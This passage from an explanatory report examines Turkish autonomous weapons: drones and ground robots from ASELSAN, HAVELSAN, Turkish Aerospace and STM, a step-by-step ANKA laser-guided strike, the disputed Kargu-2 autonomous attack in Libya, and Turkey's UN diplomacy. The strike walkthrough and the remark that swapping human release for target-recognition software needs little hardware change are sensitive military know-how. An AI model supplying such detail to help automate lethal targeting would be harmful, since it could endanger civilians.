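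ASELSAN also builds unmanned vehicles. ASLAN, a small ground vehicle, can carry a remotely operated machine gun. ASELSAN advertises that the vehicle can drive itself along a set route while an operator controls the gun. TurDef's *NATO Highlights Turkiye as a Key Player at Steadfast Dart* (2026) pictures it among the Turkish equipment at a NATO exercise in Germany. ASELSAN and the Sefine shipyard also developed MARLIN, an unmanned boat for electronic warfare and other missions. In *Denizkurdu-I/2026*, Cazalet (2026) reported from a Turkish naval exercise that the navy is working such craft into its plans and training.

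### HAVELSAN: simulators, mixed teams and a language model

HAVELSAN's oldest business in this field is building simulators for aircraft such as the F-16 and the Boeing 737, in which software simulates the weather, faults and sometimes the enemy. No real target is involved, but simulation matters for autonomy because developers can run thousands of cheap trials before a vehicle moves. But software that does well in simulation can still fail when a real vehicle meets dust, glare or a kind of truck that nobody modelled.

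BARKAN, which HAVELSAN introduced in 2021, is an armed ground vehicle weighing roughly half a tonne. The company says that the vehicle can drive under remote control or follow a route by itself, that its cameras help to detect and track objects, and that an operator controls the machine gun. HAVELSAN gives more information about BARKAN's driving than about how reliably it distinguishes soldiers from civilians.

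BARKAN is part of a larger HAVELSAN concept called "Digital Troops", in which it works with small drones and unmanned boats under shared control software. A drone might spot a vehicle behind a wall and send the vehicle's position to BARKAN, which drives to a place with a clear view. Software automatically shares positions, divides up tasks and handles much of the movement. The operator gives the team a task and should approve any use of weapons.

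Such teams would save little manpower if each vehicle needed its own driver, so the aim is for one person to supervise several. This changes the operator's job even if the rule on firing stays the same. If one operator supervises ten vehicles and each reports a possible target every five minutes, the operator has 30 seconds per report, including the time to work out which vehicle sent it. The operator still approves every attack but is much less likely to notice a mistake.

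HAVELSAN also makes command software for headquarters and ships. After an exercise, the strongly pro-government newspaper Yeni Akit announced that the world's armies would be commanded with Turkish software (*Dev tatbikata HAVELSAN damgası*, 2026), though other armies may be reluctant to adopt it.

MAIN, HAVELSAN's AI platform, has a language model with 9 billion parameters, small enough for an institution to run on a single server without sending anything over the internet. This is its main appeal to a military customer. HAVELSAN offers MAIN for work such as answering questions from an organisation's own documents and summarising text.

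None of that is detection, tracking or firing, but MAIN could still influence an attack indirectly if a staff officer asked it to summarise twenty intelligence reports and it left out the one that mentioned a school. The officer would remain formally responsible for a decision based on a bad summary. A 9-billion-parameter model is also small by late-2026 standards, and running it on a secure server does not make its answers more accurate.

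### Turkish Aerospace: ANKA and Aksungur

Turkish Aerospace makes large drones that fly at medium altitude for a day or more. The figures below come from the company, and the information about buyers comes from official announcements and press reports.

| | ANKA | Aksungur |
|---|---|---|
| First flight | December 2010 | March 2019 |
| Engines | One | Two |
| Maximum endurance | More than 30 hours | Up to 50 hours |
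| Maximum payload | More than 350 kg | 750 kg |
| Foreign buyers include | Tunisia, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Indonesia | Angola, Kyrgyzstan |

A drone does not reach its maximum flight time and maximum payload on the same flight. In its maker's 2020 tests, Aksungur flew for 49 hours without weapons and 28 hours with twelve MAM-L guided munitions. The munitions weigh 22 kg each, or 264 kg in total, about a third of the advertised payload.

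Both aircraft can take off, follow a route and land automatically. Their crews operate the cameras, choose targets and release weapons. ANKA has the stronger combat record. Turkey used it over northern Syria in 2020 and lost at least one there. That use is good evidence that the aircraft and its weapons work, but no evidence of automated targeting, because crews on the ground chose the targets.

The newest ANKA, the ANKA III, is a jet-powered flying wing that first flew in December 2023. Turkish Aerospace lists its payload as 1,200 kg and wants it to be hard to detect on radar. It is meant to fly deep into defended airspace, where it will face more jamming than its predecessors, so the company has a stronger reason to let it act without a link to its operator.

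Baykar, Turkey's best-known drone maker, is a family-owned company based in Istanbul, not Ankara. Baykar's *Bayraktar TB3 UCAV Makes a Show of Force at NATO Exercise* puts the company's exports at $2.2 billion in 2025.

### An ANKA strike, step by step

This is how an attack with a laser-guided MAM-L, made by Roketsan, would normally go. Turkish procedures may differ in detail.

1. The crew enters a route and tells the aircraft what to do if it loses its link, usually to circle or fly home.
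2. ANKA takes off automatically while the crew watches the instruments.
3. The autopilot flies to the search area. On the ANKA-S version, a satellite link lets the crew stay in control beyond the horizon.
4. An operator searches with the camera. Software steadies the picture and may point out moving objects.
5. The operator marks one object, and the camera tracks it automatically.
6. The crew and a commander decide what the object is, who is near it and whether they may attack.
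7. The operator points a laser at the target. A computer works out whether the munition can reach it, and the crew releases the weapon.
8. The munition steers itself towards the reflected laser light. The operator keeps the laser on the target, and can swing it onto empty ground if a child runs into view early enough.
9. The crew examines the damage and decides whether to attack again.

Software does nearly all the work in steps 2 and 3 and much of it in steps 5 and 8. People make the most important decisions in steps 5, 6 and 7 and keep some control until seconds before impact. If the link fails before release, the attack does not happen.

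Removing them would require very little change to the hardware. The aircraft already has a camera, a tracker, a laser and a release mechanism. A developer would need to add software that recognises a class of target and let that software give the release command. The drone and most of its marketing material would look the same, so an outside observer cannot tell from the aircraft or from footage of a strike how much the operator did. The same problem arises with the Kargu-2, made by the Ankara company STM.

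The case for making that change is strongest where communication is poor. SSB makes a similar argument in the ALFA scenario on undersea infrastructure, saying that limited communication calls for autonomous systems. Radio hardly travels through seawater, so a submerged vehicle cannot easily receive instructions. Autonomy is reasonable for guarding a pipeline, since the vehicle can record what it detects and report later. If the vehicle is armed, the buyer has to choose between a weapon that holds fire when it loses contact and one that decides by itself whether to fire. Jamming creates the same choice in the air. More robust links, including the laser links SSB wants to test, would let commanders keep a person involved for longer.

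### Action 12: from defence to civilian robots

The government also wants civilian industry to benefit from this work. Daily Sabah's *In AI, Türkiye wants to replicate gains achieved in defense industry* describes the defence sector as a future pillar of the country's AI effort, and Action 12 of the Action Plan applies the idea through a robotics programme. Sanayi ve Teknoloji Bakanlığı leads the programme, with SSB among its partners. It covers factory inspection, farm robots, search and rescue, self-driving vehicles and early work on humanoid robots, as well as autonomous systems for defence and security.

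By the end of 2027, the Ministry wants to start at least three projects that transfer technology from defence to civilian use. This target is easy to meet because the projects only have to start, which might take no more than three signed agreements and a first meeting. The Ministry also wants three test sites and two joint university–industry robotics centres by then, and at least five export or joint development agreements by 2030. It plans to encourage transfers with joint accelerator programmes and incentives for technology that has both military and civilian uses.

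Some of this technology could be very useful in civilian work. A robot that maps a tunnel without satellite navigation for ALFA could do the same in a collapsed mine, and tracking software for a gun mount could help a farm machine follow a row of crops. Navigation and tracking should be fairly easy to adapt, but target selection has no obvious civilian market.

In Action 12, the Ministry says transfers of technology out of the defence sector must respect human oversight, export controls and data security, and must take account of dual-use risks. It sets no equivalent oversight condition for the autonomous defence systems in the same programme. The plan would therefore explicitly require human oversight of a crop-spraying robot derived from a military vehicle, but not of the vehicle itself.

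## Did a Kargu-2 attack people on its own in Libya, and what has Turkey said about such weapons?

Nobody has shown publicly that a Kargu-2 chose and attacked people by itself in Libya. The UN experts whose report prompted the claim found that Turkey had supplied the drone and wrote that such weapons could attack without a link to an operator. They gave no date, place or victim for such an attack. Turkey's diplomats say that people should keep control of AI weapons, but they oppose using the UN talks to prepare a binding treaty.

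### STM and the Kargu

STM, an Ankara company that Al-Monitor describes as state-owned, designs warships, submarines and small drones. Its best-known product, the Kargu, is a loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead, waits over an area and then dives into a target. Its four rotors let it hover, and one soldier can carry it.

STM says the Kargu weighs about 7 kg, flies for about half an hour, has a range of 5 to 10 km and carries a warhead of a little over a kilogram, though the figures differ slightly between versions. The warhead can kill people in the open or disable a light vehicle. An operator can call off an attack and fly the drone back. STM has also advertised swarms of up to 20 Kargus. It sells a smaller loitering munition too, the Alpagu, a winged drone of about 2 kg that a soldier fires from a tube.

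The Turkish armed forces use the Kargu, and STM says it has exported the drone to about ten countries. It names few of them, so outsiders can't easily check the number. STM was still marketing the Kargu in 2025.

STM's account of the drone's autonomy changed after the UN report. The company had earlier advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" and an effective response to targets such as a "vehicle, person etc." James Vincent quoted these phrases in a 2021 article for The Verge, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study in the Red Cross's online casebook. STM also claimed that the drone could tell targets apart by facial features, according to *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

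In response to such claims, Stop Killer Robots (2019), a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote to the Turkish government. It asked whether Turkey meant to let the Kargu fire without meaningful human control, and whether Turkish forces would use it in Syria in 2020, as New Scientist had reported.

In 2021 STM denied that the Kargu-2 had attacked targets autonomously in Libya, as Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. In later product descriptions, STM also leaves the strike to the operator, under what it calls a "man-in-the-loop" principle.

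STM's 2019 advertising and its 2021 denial could both be true. Software can recognise a person, follow them and steer the dive, but still wait for an operator's command before starting the attack. However, STM had a commercial motive to make the drone sound futuristic in 2019, and by 2021 it had a diplomatic motive to sound cautious. Both statements are weak evidence of how the drones in Libya worked without access to the software they ran.

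### What the UN experts wrote

The UN Security Council set up its Panel of Experts on Libya in 2011 to monitor sanctions, including an arms embargo. The panel's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) is 548 pages long and has two paragraphs on autonomous weapons.

In early 2020, forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in eastern Libya, were trying to take Tripoli from the UN-backed Government of National Accord. Turkey supplied the government with air defences, howitzers, drones and military advisers, and sent frigates to cover the coast. By early June, government forces had pushed Haftar's troops away from the capital. The Panel judged that Turkish technology had been decisive.

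The Panel wrote that "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" attacked supply convoys and fleeing troops during the retreat. It listed the Kargu-2 and "other loitering munitions" as examples of autonomous systems. It said users had programmed these systems to attack without needing a data link, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability.

The "or" means the sentence would be true even if the unmanned combat aerial vehicles had done all the hunting. Those are large drones with crews on the ground, Baykar's TB2 and probably Turkish Aerospace's ANKA-S. The word "find" implies that the weapon looks for a target after launch, whereas a fire-and-forget missile follows a target that somebody picked beforehand.

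Press accounts usually put the attack in March 2020, but the Panel gives no date. The government announced its offensive on 27 March, and the retreat followed. The Panel identified the Kargu-2 in Libya on 27 May, in the last weeks of fighting around Tripoli. If there was an attack, it seems more likely to have happened between April and June.

### Four claims and their evidence

The Kargu-2's presence in Libya is well established. The Panel lists it in a table of embargo violations, names Turkey as responsible and includes a one-page infographic on the drone (annex 30). For several other weapons in the table, the Panel notes its evidence, such as satellite imagery or confidential sources, but it notes none for the Kargu-2. Still, tracing arms deliveries was the Panel's main job, and it was experienced at it.

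The evidence that the drone could attack without a data link is weaker. The Panel states this as fact but cites no manual, test or examination of a captured Kargu. A general footnote to this part of the report lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, two published analyses, the Panel's own analysis and social media. STM's advertising makes the ability plausible, but the Panel may have based its claim on that advertising.

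The ability could also be modest. Suppose an operator marks a truck on the screen, the link drops, and the drone keeps following the truck and hits it. The drone has attacked without a data link, but a person chose the target. UNIDIR likewise argues that if the Kargus only locked onto targets and tracked them, they were closer to heat-seeking missiles than to true autonomous weapons.

The Panel gives little evidence on whether anyone used the Kargu-2 in an autonomous mode in Libya. It describes in general terms how users had programmed the weapons but reports no particular attack. It also says the weapons "remotely engaged" the retreating forces, which might suggest an operator at the controls or might only mean "from a distance". Jamming could have given the government side a motive to use a drone that needs no link to its operator, but the Panel does not record anyone doing so.

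The claim that a Kargu-2 killed someone on its own rests partly on a misreading. The Verge took the Panel's phrase "significant casualties" to mean Haftar's troops, but it must refer to losses of the Pantsir S-1, a Russian-made air defence system. The Panel mentions the Pantsir just before the phrase and adds that the losses occurred even when "used in a passive electro-optical role", which means finding aircraft with cameras instead of radar.

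Attacks on convoys very probably killed people. But Haftar's forces were also attacked with howitzers, rockets and remotely piloted drones, and the Panel does not attribute any deaths to a Kargu-2.

Some of the passage might describe a different weapon. In the same table, the Panel lists a Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, among arms for the government side. It identified the Harpy on 6 April 2020 but names no supplier. The Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, can stay over an area for up to nine hours, searching for air defence radar signals, and dive onto a radar without an operator. The Panel's description of weapons that find their own targets and help to defeat Pantsirs fits the Harpy at least as well as the Kargu-2. But a Harpy would be little use against a lorry with no radar, so it can't explain the attacks on ordinary convoys.

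No later public evidence seems to have settled any of this. According to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026), the Panel again found Turkey in breach of the embargo, along with Belarus, Egypt, Italy and Pakistan. That finding concerns arms supplies and doesn't address how a drone picked its targets in 2020. Turkey could help by releasing records, but it gave the Panel little information at the time. In 2021 the Panel found that Turkey, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates had repeatedly breached their duty to cooperate by leaving questions about arms supplies unanswered or answering them without detail.

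### How a cautious sentence became a killer robot

The claim became stronger as people shortened the Panel's sentence. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* opened by stating as fact that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers in Libya, and only then added "if confirmed". It quoted the words "hunted down and ... engaged", leaving out "remotely". Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* cut the reference to unmanned combat aerial vehicles, which made it appear that autonomous weapons had done all the hunting. The campaign then called for urgent negotiations on prohibitions and regulations. It may well be right to want a treaty, but the edited quotation makes its evidence look much stronger than it is.

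Specialists disagreed about how much to read into the passage. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher whose article helped start the coverage, told The Verge that the Panel "heavily implies" the use of machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London, whose reading is closer to the text, replied that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but that "we don't necessarily know if it was", according to the article in Rešlová.

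Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations thought the incident was nothing new. According to an account by Utrecht University, she pointed out that armies had used loitering munitions for some time, notably in Nagorno-Karabakh, and that the novelty was the UN experts' decision to call them lethal autonomous weapons systems. Her point is fair about the label but less convincing about the technology, because a Harpy looks for radar signals, whereas a Kargu classifies images. Kallenborn told The Verge that a child walking down a street isn't carrying a high-powered radar, but an image classifier could mistake the child for a soldier.

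UNIDIR thought it pointless to argue over whether this was the first truly autonomous attack. Observers on the ground could not have told whether the drones were acting autonomously, and even taking one apart might not reveal everything it could do. The same difficulty would affect any treaty that bans "autonomous" weapons. UNIDIR also predicted that the first users of autonomous weapons were more likely to be those willing to fight with unreliable weapons and untroubled by harm to bystanders than the rich states that lead in developing the technology.

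### Would such an attack be legal?

Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, also considers the search for a first robot killing misguided. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he asks whether people could use such a drone without breaking the law of armed conflict. That law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish fighters from civilians, and it makes commanders responsible for the weapons they deploy, whether or not a person approves each strike.

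A camera can't easily distinguish fighters from civilians, especially in a civil war, where fighters may wear civilian clothes and a farmer may carry a rifle to defend land. Nasu responds that a commander can limit where and when the drone operates. If the area holds no civilians, and the commander has taken every feasible precaution to keep it that way, the drone can't mistake a civilian for a fighter.

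But an empty area does not protect fighters who are wounded or want to surrender, whom nobody may lawfully attack. Retreating troops are still legitimate targets, but some may be badly hurt. Software might detect a man dropping his rifle, but it would have more trouble recognising that a man is unconscious or has internal injuries that prevent him from throwing his rifle away. Nasu argues that sending out a drone knowing that it cannot spare such people may amount to an order to give no quarter, which is a war crime.

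Nasu also doubts that a comprehensive ban would work, since states rarely give up a weapon before they have discovered its military benefits. He asks why a drone that picks out fighters accurately would be less humane than artillery that hits everyone in an area. The comparison favours the drone only if it is accurate, and nobody has published figures for how often the Kargu-2's software mistakes a civilian for a fighter.

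### Turkey's position at the UN

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a result. Turkey's *Working Paper* (2024) calls the CCW the right place to deal with autonomous weapons.

Turkey's general statements sound fairly strict. In a 2025 paper on military AI, *Submission of views on the Opportunities and Challenges*, Turkey asks for human control, judgment, oversight and accountability to "remain central" to decisions. In a statement to a General Assembly committee the same year, it also endorsed "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners use.

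Its diplomats were more guarded when they had to agree to a detailed text. After three years of work, a group of experts under the CCW adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement on 4 September 2026, according to United Nations (2026). Shortly before the adoption, Turkey's delegate put several conditions on record, which appear in a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition:

- References to human control and judgment create no legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law.
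- They do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.
- Weapons may carry out autonomous functions within limits that a person authorised beforehand, including for navigation and self-protection.
- The text must not become a step towards a legally binding instrument.
- States need not share source code, training data or other proprietary technology, and remain free to pursue legitimate research and industrial work.

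The delegate also stressed that Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that requires its parties to review whether new weapons are legal. Turkey would therefore carry out legal reviews only as far as its own obligations require. It accepted the text as a "technical reference" but did not concede that its rules bind every state as customary law.

In that statement, Turkey treated the group's working definition as descriptive and open to change, and did not offer its own. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. But the definition excludes a weapon when the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen the specific target or group of targets.

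Norway's delegate had tested an earlier draft of this exception on 1 September, in the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A particular convoy of tanks on a particular road would count as a chosen group, but "enemy vehicles" in general would not. By that distinction, an operator in Libya who sent a Kargu-2 after one convoy would not have used an autonomous weapon, even if the software decided which truck to hit. An operator who told it to attack any of Haftar's vehicles along the coast would have. The Panel's report does not contain enough information to tell these cases apart.

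### The votes and the review conference

Since 2023 the General Assembly has also voted on resolutions about autonomous weapons. Turkey abstained in each of the first three years.

| Vote in the General Assembly | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The resolutions created no binding rules. The 2025 text called for CCW members to finish their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots (2025) explained. Turkey was willing to discuss the elements but not to treat them as the start of a treaty, so abstaining fit its position. The abstention also put Turkey in a small minority. *The Political Landscape* (2025) cites a count in which 129 of 195 states favoured a binding instrument, 12 opposed one and 54 were undecided.

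The CCW's review conference in November 2026 was the obvious moment to begin negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia and the United States weakened the text over several days. In the early hours of 21 November, "negotiate" became "elaborate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the result as minimal.

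Much of the bargaining took place in private, and it is unclear what Turkey's delegates did there. Løvold blames Russia and the United States and does not mention Turkey. Still, the outcome fits the position Turkey set out in September, since it keeps the talks inside the CCW and lets every member veto binding rules.

### Turkey's diplomacy and STM's drone

Under its stated position, Turkey could argue that a Kargu that finds a truck by itself is acting within limits a person authorised, provided an operator has approved the area, a time limit and the type of target. STM's chief executive has described a stricter practice, in which an operator must start the attack. If that account is right, Turkey could accept a rule requiring a person to approve each Kargu strike without giving up anything the drone does today.

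The Red Cross proposed a much tighter rule in the 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and for limits on the rest, such as using them only against military objects and in places without civilians. A Kargu that chose a human target on its own would be illegal under that rule, however accurate its software.

Turkey has reasonable arguments for its caution. A treaty without Russia and the United States would restrict its members but leave two of the largest arsenals unrestricted. Requiring constant human control could also rule out some close-range air defence. Turkey argues that AI can reduce civilian deaths by identifying targets more precisely, which is possible. No arms exporter wants to give its source code to competitors, either.

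These arguments are weaker for a small drone used to hunt people on a road. Its crew usually has more time than a gunner facing a missile and loses little by calling off the attack. Turkey also has an obvious interest, because it owns the company that sells the drone and is its customer. Turkey's domestic rules do not address the problem, since the Action Plan does not list weapons as high-impact systems.

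Turkey's 2025 paper suggests one measure that would have helped in Libya: registration systems that let investigators trace how an AI-enabled system reached a decision and who was responsible. For a Kargu, the record would have to be kept in the operator's control unit, because the drone destroys itself when it attacks. It could show who marked the target, when the link dropped and whether anyone gave the final command. SSB could require such a log in its next order from STM without waiting for a treaty or revealing any source code.
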